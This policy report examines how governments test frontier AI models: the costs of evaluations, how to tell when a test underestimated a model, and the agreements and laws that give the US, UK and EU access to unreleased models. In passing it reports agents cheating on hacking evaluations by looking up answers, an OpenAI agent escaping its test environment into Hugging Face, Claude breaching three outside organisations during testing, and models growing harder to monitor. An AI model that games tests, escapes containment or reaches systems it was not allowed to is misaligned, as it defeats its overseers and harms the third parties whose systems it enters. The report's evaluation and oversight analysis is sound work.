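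More computing power does not always help. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings and found no improvement from the higher one in 21 of 36 cases. But for Anthropic's models, the higher setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 per model call. The result from Kapoor and colleagues is a good reason to doubt that slightly longer reasoning at each step will help, but it has little bearing on whether an agent needs more steps. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

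Irregular has proposed using the cost per success to decide when to stop an attempt. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50. This figure is high when the token limit is very low, because the model rarely succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is roughly what a thrifty attacker would pay per success. Testers who want to know the most a model can do should set a higher limit, since the hardest tasks may need more tokens. AISI has also released *optstop*, a tool that stops a test where the estimate is already precise and continues where it is still uncertain.

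### What different kinds of test add to the bill

The sums so far cover only the final runs, and elicitation can cost almost as much again. If testers try 20 versions of their prompts and tools on 10 of the tasks, twice each, they make another 400 attempts and spend $5,552 at the rates above. Skipping this work is risky, since Kapoor and colleagues found that scaffolds designed for a particular set of tasks beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on one set and 11 of 12 on another.

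Letting the model submit more than one answer is a cheaper form of elicitation. It raised scores by 6 to 17 points across the five public tests that McFadyen and colleagues used. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. Such feedback makes sense in a hacking test, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but much less sense in a test of scientific advice, where the user may not know that an answer is wrong until an experiment fails.

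Further training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, but memory is often the bigger obstacle. Changing every weight with a standard method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would need 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Testers need far less memory if they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on. They then have to run the whole test again on each trained version. Testers who depend on an API may not be able to buy further training, because OpenAI has closed its training service to new users and now lists only two older models for it.

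Studying a model's internals requires a lot of storage. Suppose each of a model's 60 layers produces 7,000 two-byte numbers for every token. Saving them all takes 840 kilobytes per token, or about 250 terabytes for the 300 million new tokens in the example. Testers therefore usually have to choose a few layers or moments to record.

Cyber ranges need many computers at once, though not powerful ones. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers eight practice networks with 156 internal machines, or about 20 each. Its software isolates each network and resets it between runs, because an attempt would not be informative if an earlier agent had already broken into the network. Ten parallel attempts on a network of 20 machines require 200 virtual machines. If each costs $0.10 an hour, together they cost $20 an hour, so most of the money goes to the people who design the network. Running the model also costs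 more, because attempts last longer. AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and ten attempts would cost about $1,390 at the rates in the worked example.

Trials with human participants can cost more than all of this. They show whether a model helps people do something they could not do without it, such as plan a laboratory procedure. Suppose 50% of people succeed without the model and 70% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical standard, researchers need about 95 people in each group. Paying 190 participants $300 a day for two days costs $114,000, not counting laboratory space or supervision. If the model raised success by only 10 percentage points, the trial would need about four times as many people.

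### Software and staff

Testers need software that gives the model tasks, runs the code it writes in a closed environment, scores the results and records every step. AISI built a toolkit for this called Inspect and released it publicly in 2024. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests.

Shared software saves a lot of work. Before Kapoor and colleagues built a shared system, preparing a single set of tasks could take one person a week. Afterwards it took hours. They also cut the time needed to run the tests from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines in parallel. AISI reports that Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR also built its testing platform on Inspect. AISI chose these testimonials, but changing frameworks takes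 enough work that both decisions are some evidence that Inspect is useful.

Inspect covers only part of what a government needs. In June 2026 AISI published an *Engineering Playbook* that describes the rest in five layers, with links to the code where it is public:

- Evaluate: the tests themselves, in a form that others can repeat and compare across models.
- Isolate: the closed environments in which agents run, with stronger containment for riskier work.
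- Connect: a system between researchers and developers' APIs that records requests and controls spending.
- Run: the computers, data and other tools that researchers use every day.
- Scale: the use of supercomputers to run the largest open-weight models.

AISI spent two years building all this. A new institute could start from the playbook and save much of that time, but it would still need engineers to keep the system working. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies changed the model behind an API without notice. In another case, OpenAI removed one setting from its API and several scaffolds stopped working.

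Published figures on staff are scarce. AISI took on 23 researchers in the winter of 2023–24, when it began testing models before release, and had more than 30 by May 2024. These people were building the institute as well as running tests, so these totals are a poor guide to the staff needed for one test. A firmer figure comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, which took two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks (27.5 person-weeks) but did not include building any tests of dangerous abilities.

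For the 50-task example, three people might need six weeks to adapt existing tasks, try out prompts, run the test and read the results. At an assumed $4,000 per person per week, the budget looks like this:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 500 attempts × $13.88 | $6,940 |
| Elicitation | 400 attempts × $13.88 | $5,552 |
| Virtual machines for tools | 900 attempts × 3 hours × $0.10 | $270 |
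| Staff | 18 person-weeks × $4,000 | $72,000 |
| Total | | $84,762 |

Staff account for 85% of this budget, but longer tasks would lower that share. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, the cost of running the model would rise to about $125,000, more than the salaries. Building 50 new tasks would raise the staff share again, because experts might need months to write them and check that they can be solved.

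### Signs that a test underestimated the model

Testers can easily miss an ability if they run only a few attempts. A model that succeeds on a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five attempts in a row, and testers need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Comparing models takes even more attempts. The AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If both models had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The results prove that both models can do the task, but they are weak evidence that one is better at it.

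Testers can check whether the token limit was too low by plotting the score against the tokens used. If the line is still rising at the limit, the final score is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. A flat line suggests the limit was high enough, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that different tools or a different way of dividing up the tokens might still produce gains. AISI now runs models at several limits and is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

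Broken tools are harder to spot, because a crashed browser and a failed attempt look the same in the final score. In three of the task sets that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents had run into at least one obstacle of this kind, such as a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The developer's safeguards can also distort the score. Anthropic sends many hacking and biology requests for Fable 5.2 to older models, so testers whose requests are rerouted this way may be partly measuring the wrong model.

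To find these problems, someone has to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* argues for this because agent tests rely on so much software that bugs can go unnoticed in many places. US AISI (2024), as CAISI was then called, reviewed transcripts when it tested OpenAI's o1 model jointly with the British institute. There are now too many transcripts for people to read, so AISI and others have built tools that use a language model to search them for signs of problems.

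Reading transcripts can also lower a score by revealing cheating. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations in July 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents had looked up the answers online.

Suppose the model in the example succeeds in 200 of 500 attempts, a rate of 40%, and the transcripts show broken tools in 120 of the 300 failures. With working tools, the rate could have been anywhere from 40%, if all 120 attempts still failed, to 64%, if they all succeeded. Repeating those attempts with working tools would cost about $1,670.

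## Getting access through agreements with developers

The British and American governments need a developer's consent to test a model before release, so both have relied on voluntary agreements with companies. But in September 2026 Britain lost early access to new American models because the White House asked the developers to hold them back.

### What an agreement has to settle

An agreement has to define which models it covers, and product names may not help. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks many requests about hacking and biology. Mythos 5.1 answers more of them, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. An agreement that covered only models offered to the public might give a government access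 to Fable 5.1 but not to Mythos 5.1, which could do more harm. The government and the developer also have to decide whether to include minor updates and models that the developer uses only internally.

The agreement should say when access begins and how long it lasts. A test that starts the night before launch is nominally pre-release, but it leaves the developer no time to fix any problems. The two sides also have to agree on the level of access.

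METR's work on Mythos 5.1 shows how specific these terms can be. METR (2026) disclosed that, before the release, Anthropic gave it API access with visible reasoning for 10 business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Anthropic did not pay for the work. It could review and edit the summary METR drafted. A company with this right can remove details that would help an attacker, but it can also tone down criticism, and readers cannot tell which it did. METR's main protection was that the final text needed its approval, which it gave.

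Governments need stricter secrecy terms than METR does because their testers may have to protect classified knowledge as well as the developer's secrets. The agreement must therefore specify whether the developer, other agencies, allied governments or legislators may see the results, and how much the testers may publish.

The agreement also needs to set out how either side can leave. A developer that withdraws can stop sharing new models, but the testers will still know a lot about the old ones, so their duty of secrecy has to continue after the agreement ends.

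### The promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House that included security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. According to *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which the White House published that September, the companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress had still not agreed on such rules three years later.

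In November 2023, governments and ten companies discussed testing at the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, records that they recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. It does not commit any company to handing over a particular model, by a particular date or at a particular level of access. The UK government's press release described the outcome more boldly, as a "ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing" that involved tests before and after deployment.

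The statement was also ambiguous about which government should do the testing. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", and most frontier models come from American companies. But the participants added that other governments were still responsible for protecting their citizens in countries where people use the models. An American official could therefore cite the statement as a reason for the United States to test first, and a British official could cite it as a reason for Britain to test the models too.

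In spring 2024 Politico reported that only London-based Google DeepMind had given the British institute access to models before release. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without a British pre-release test. Its co-founder Jack Clark, who had co-written the 2021 proposal for government monitoring of AI, called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. People at other developers worried that testers might leak trade secrets or delay releases.

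AISI's publications from the time fit this account. AISI's *Our fourth progress report* says that its first published results, in May 2024, came from tests of publicly available models. These publications do not prove that developers had refused early access, since AISI could have kept results on unreleased models private.

The Center for AI Safety concluded that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Readers of the newsletter objected that they could find no published text of the commitment. One thought the companies had probably made a verbal agreement and violated its spirit. Another suspected that the agreement was only the Bletchley statement. The statement's wording makes it hard to accuse any company of breaking a specific promise. But a few months after announcing a testing plan, the British government could not count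 on getting the models.

### The CAISI and AISI agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave it access to each company's "major new models" both "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These terms were much more specific than anything in the Bletchley statement, though a company and a tester might disagree about which models are "major". The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover other frontier developers.

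Britain's position improved too. Before the end of 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers with known agreements to five. NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments and leave room to adapt as AI advances. They are also meant to help the government understand international competition in AI, so CAISI is gathering information for industrial and foreign policy as well.

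AISI's access is also voluntary. The table compares what is known about the two institutes' arrangements with the terms of the executive order Trump signed a month after CAISI's announcement.

| | CAISI's agreements | AISI's arrangements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Major new models", in the 2024 agreements | New models that developers choose to share | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
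| Timing | Before and after release | Usually before release, and afterwards | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Depth of access | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | Has included several versions of developers' filters | Not specified in the order |
| Results | Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback | AISI publishes some findings | Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" |
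| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes, on paper |

CAISI and AISI do similar work but bargain from very different positions. CAISI deals mostly with companies under its own government's jurisdiction, and that government is also a large customer, while AISI has to persuade foreign companies. Even Google DeepMind, AISI's closest partner in 2024, belongs to an American company.

### Executive Order 14409

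Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. In section 3, he gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, 60 days to set up a system for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. The order's text in the Federal Register describes how the system should work.

The agencies first develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can hack. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA determines which models qualify, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and other officials. Secrecy stops developers from training their models on the tests, but it also makes it hard for them to tell whether a model will cross the threshold. The order therefore lets developers ask the government while a model is still in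 development.

A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The review period is therefore tied to this limited release, and the public may get the model much later. If a developer plans to give the model to selected banks on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The full 30 days is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, but a developer could offer three days and still comply with the order.

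The order requires protections for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, including rules on nondisclosure, cybersecurity and theft of the model by insiders. But it creates no rights enforceable against the United States in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on some other law.

The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. This gives officials some influence over who gets a powerful model first, even though, under the order, nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. That limit applies only to the section, so it doesn't affect the government's other powers, including its power to restrict exports.

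The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, only a consulting role. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, the government still needs CAISI's agreements to learn whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The Congressional Research Service said the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing funding, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

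Rozen reported that the White House official who announced the finished framework on 3 August gave no immediate details about the metrics or how the government would report results. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is not classified, but that the White House refused to release it. CBS News found that the White House had still not published the final version on 10 September. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so they had a chance to shape rules that smaller developers and the public could not read.

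### How voluntary the American system is

Shortly before the White House finished the framework, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was unclear whether the framework would be truly voluntary. The government had given reason for doubt in June, when it imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that stopped foreign users from getting either model. The Commerce Department was concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards.

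In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI previously made those decisions. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of the CNBC report on ChinaTechNews. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases by private companies.

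A developer that refused a 30-day review would be refusing a government that had recently cut off its foreign customers. This probably makes American developers more willing to cooperate than the order's text alone would. It also means much depends on officials' judgment, and companies may find the officials' reasons hard to challenge because the standards are secret. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with the order.

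### The dispute over British access

The British government had no comparable leverage. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it gave access only to American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that AISI had not received the model beforehand and that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". The Financial Times revealed AISI's exclusion, which led to fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026). The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

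AISI still had access to some new models. In the same week, it tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September and classified as having a "critical" level of hacking ability. AISI could also test Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer once it was on sale, but it did not have access to the version with looser safeguards, which METR, a private American organisation, had already tested.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official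 confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic appeared to be complying but declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted American systems secured before developers shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because each additional organisation with access makes it more likely that someone will leak or exploit a flaw before the software's owners can fix it. The argument is weaker for models already on the market. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the request covered the models launched on 22 September. If so, customers could already use them when the request became public.

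A senior official also told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier seems to conflict with that policy, unless American testers had already finished with the model.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By then, nearly six weeks had passed since the release of Mythos 5.1. The restriction may have lasted longer than the 17 days between Politico's report and the Telegraph's.

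Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites the Telegraph's report that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes for the change. Butcher writes that an order had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but Politico called it a request and said that Anthropic had already withheld the model. The difference matters because a company can decline a request, so Anthropic might have been free to let AISI test the model.

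Neither Butcher nor The Straits Times mentions a written guarantee that AISI would keep its access, or a rule about which country tests first. The White House could apparently make the same request before the next release.

### The White House accord

While AISI was waiting, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies and agreed on new promises with them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the end of September, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026). Some reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended), allow independent audits and have a committee of board members review reports on their internal controls.

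Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". According to Duball, independent auditors provide the outside scrutiny, and government testers are not promised access. The auditors might still help governments if they report serious problems to officials. For government testing, whether they have to report those problems matters more than whether there is an audit.

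The administration was firmer about security incidents. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report those involving their models. CAISI or the NSA could use such reports to decide what to test for, but only after something has gone wrong.

### The case for and against voluntary access

A strong argument for voluntary agreements is that they can be made and changed quickly. AISI was testing unreleased models within months of its launch, without waiting for a law. CAISI could renegotiate its 2024 agreements as the technology and the government's priorities changed. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a review system, while Congress was still considering bills that would require tests before release. A law that specified the models and methods of 2024 might have missed much of what testers needed in 2026.

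Cooperation can also give testers information that a legal duty might not, such as the known weaknesses of a developer's filters. A tester often needs an engineer at the company to explain why a result looks strange or to repair a broken connection. If a regulator could use the answers to impose a fine, the company might have its lawyers check them first. Developers also benefit when a test finds a flaw they can fix before release.

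Relying on a developer's trust for access may make testers too cautious. An institute that needs next month's model has a reason not to embarrass the company that controls access to it. It could delay a critical finding or word it gently, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. A government can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance with the developer on what it may publish, so that it does not have to negotiate over each critical report.

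Voluntary access is also least certain when a government needs it most. A developer with a particularly dangerous model, a close competitor and a planned launch date has strong reasons to avoid delay. In 2024 AISI struggled to get early access when developers raised practical and commercial objections. In 2026 at least one developer withheld a model that AISI wanted, and the US government was involved. The two episodes had different causes, but AISI could not insist on a test in either case.

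Replacing agreements with a statute would deal with a developer that refuses access, but a British law would not necessarily have solved the September dispute, because the US government could still have restricted exports of the model. Britain would then have needed an agreement with Washington as well as with Anthropic. The agreement with Washington could set a deadline for the American review, after which AISI would get the model automatically, or require the United States to share its results.

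Governments had already agreed at Bletchley to plan to share test results with countries where people would use the models, as far as they securely could. Britain could have learned something about Mythos 5.1 from shared results while AISI had no access to it. But AISI would have had to trust the American tests without being able to repeat them, and the US government might have withheld the most useful findings as classified.

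## Getting access through law

A law can give a government the right to test a model without the developer's consent. The European Union's AI Act is such a law, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had used its right to demand access to a model. Britain has no such law, and the US Congress has only considered bills.

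### The EU procedure

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so officials may hear about it while it is still in training.

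The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, starts by requesting documents. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it can request the records that the Act already requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The office may first hold a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation with the developer.

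*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office test a model on two grounds, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can check whether a developer is obeying the Act, but only if the developer's documents have not settled the question. It can also investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the alert as a trigger, but the words "in particular" suggest that officials can act without one. For either purpose, the Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

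If an evaluation has a bad result, *Article 93* allows the Commission to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Officials who never test a model therefore cannot use this power, which is one of their main ones. A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

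Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, deliberately or through negligence, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company what it has found and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

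The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers rushed the change through so that the new dates would apply before 2 August. The lawmakers did not change the wording of Articles 91, 92 and 101.

### What the Commission can ask for

Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The detail is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Depending on the purpose of the test, the Commission can ask for:

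- the model's weights
- the computers that run the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is working
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

This covers almost everything in the highest level of access that Charnock and colleagues described. The regulation does not explicitly mention further training or removing safeguards, but it forbids technical or other constraints that would "materially impede" a proper evaluation. A filter that blocks every question about viruses would surely impede a test of biological knowledge.

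Officials can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer cannot grant access but limit testers to a few requests a minute. They can make the developer stop logging their activity, so that it cannot learn the test questions and train the next model on them. The regulation contains no rule on who pays for the computing. That hardly matters for a $7,000 test, but it could cause arguments over one that needs billions of tokens per attempt.

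When choosing an outside expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, staff or resources with the developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. The groups with the most experience of testing frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, got much of it by working with developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

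### Whether the power covers unreleased models

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so developers can argue that the Commission has no right to test a model until they release it. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the main training run as the start of a model's life cycle, and therefore of the duty to manage systemic risks.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made this a practical dispute. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's Claude got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape in this way. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic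 replies as probes loom* that sources told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The narrow reading would leave the EU with a strong right to test models that customers already have, but a weak right to test them before release. The British and American institutes often see models before release but can't require developers to give them this access.

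### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials had been very cooperative until then. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies.

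In September a Commission spokesman reminded developers that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the office found these insufficient, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports.

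In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asking the Commission to move on to evaluations. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

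In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. Stanciuc writes that a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By then more than three months had passed since the first requests, and both companies had released several new models.

Starting with questions is reasonable, and the Act requires it for compliance checks. But the AI Office can go straight to an evaluation when the concern is a systemic risk. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer broke the law.

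### Britain's missing power

On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, and the second was the lack of any statutory power to get access to models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, praises AISI's work but notes that this work has depended on voluntary cooperation. Such cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that developers will disclose incidents, or that anything will happen when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

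The last point goes beyond access. If AISI had a right to test but nobody could delay a release, a model could launch even after AISI found a serious danger in it. The committee therefore lists a power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap, along with controls on models that developers use internally and a duty to produce safety evidence before release.

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. AISI warned the Prime Minister 11 days after the committee's report, but Burnham's public response left outside evaluation voluntary.

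Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the UK communications regulator Ofcom can already require a large online service to let it watch remotely while the service tests its algorithms. Parliament could create a similar power for frontier models without inventing a new kind of regulation, though testing for dangerous abilities would need much deeper access.

### American reporting rules and bills

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 is the closest the United States has come to a general federal duty on AI developers. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the government about the training, who held the weights, how they protected them and how the model did in the company's own safety tests. In September 2024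 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The order gave officials test results but no right to run the model themselves. It would still have helped with the worst case that *The Closing Window* describes, because officials would have known that a powerful model existed.

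In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed going much further. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day.

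The bill clearly applies before release, which would settle the question the EU left open. Its weakness is that its threshold is based on training computation, which is easy to measure but doesn't reflect how much a finished model can gain from a higher token limit, as AISI's hacking tests show. A model just below the threshold, run with plenty of computing power, might be more dangerous than one just above it.

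Two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, introduced a newer bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The next Congress may be more receptive. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. But Executive Order 14409 suggests that Trump might veto a mandatory testing law.

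Export controls like those of June 2026 already give the administration leverage over developers. But they don't specify how long a test may last, what access it needs or who sees the result, so the developer and the testers have to negotiate these points under pressure.

### State laws and China's filing system

American states have moved faster than Congress, but their laws mostly require developers to disclose more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

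New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither state gives officials a right to run a model. Testers can use published safety plans and incident reports to decide what to look for and when, but in both cases the developer decides what the evidence shows.

China requires companies to file a generative AI service with the internet regulator for review before offering it to the public, if the service could influence public opinion. Companies must also give inspectors technical support and explain their training data. Before filing, they test the model themselves on at least 2,000 questions. Most of the review concerns prohibited content, including political content, so it is a poor guide to testing for hacking or biological weapons. But it shows that a government can make pre-release checks a routine condition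 of entering a large market.

| Law or proposal | Can officials test the model? | Before release? | Maximum or minimum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Disputed | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | No, only receive test results | Yes | None in the order itself |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | At least $1 million a day |
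| California's frontier AI law | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's filing system | Yes | Yes | Service cannot launch |

### Objections to compelled access

Developers' first concern is usually trade secrets. The EU's rules offer substantial protection, since outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and must have adequate security before the Commission appoints them. The protection is weaker if the Commission opens a case, because it must then show the company under investigation the documents in its file, including those from other companies. Normally only named outside lawyers and experts can read the unredacted versions, and they must report any job they take with the company or its competitors over the following three years. A developer that supplies documents voluntarily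 is treated as having agreed to this. Companies may therefore wait for a formal request before sharing useful information.

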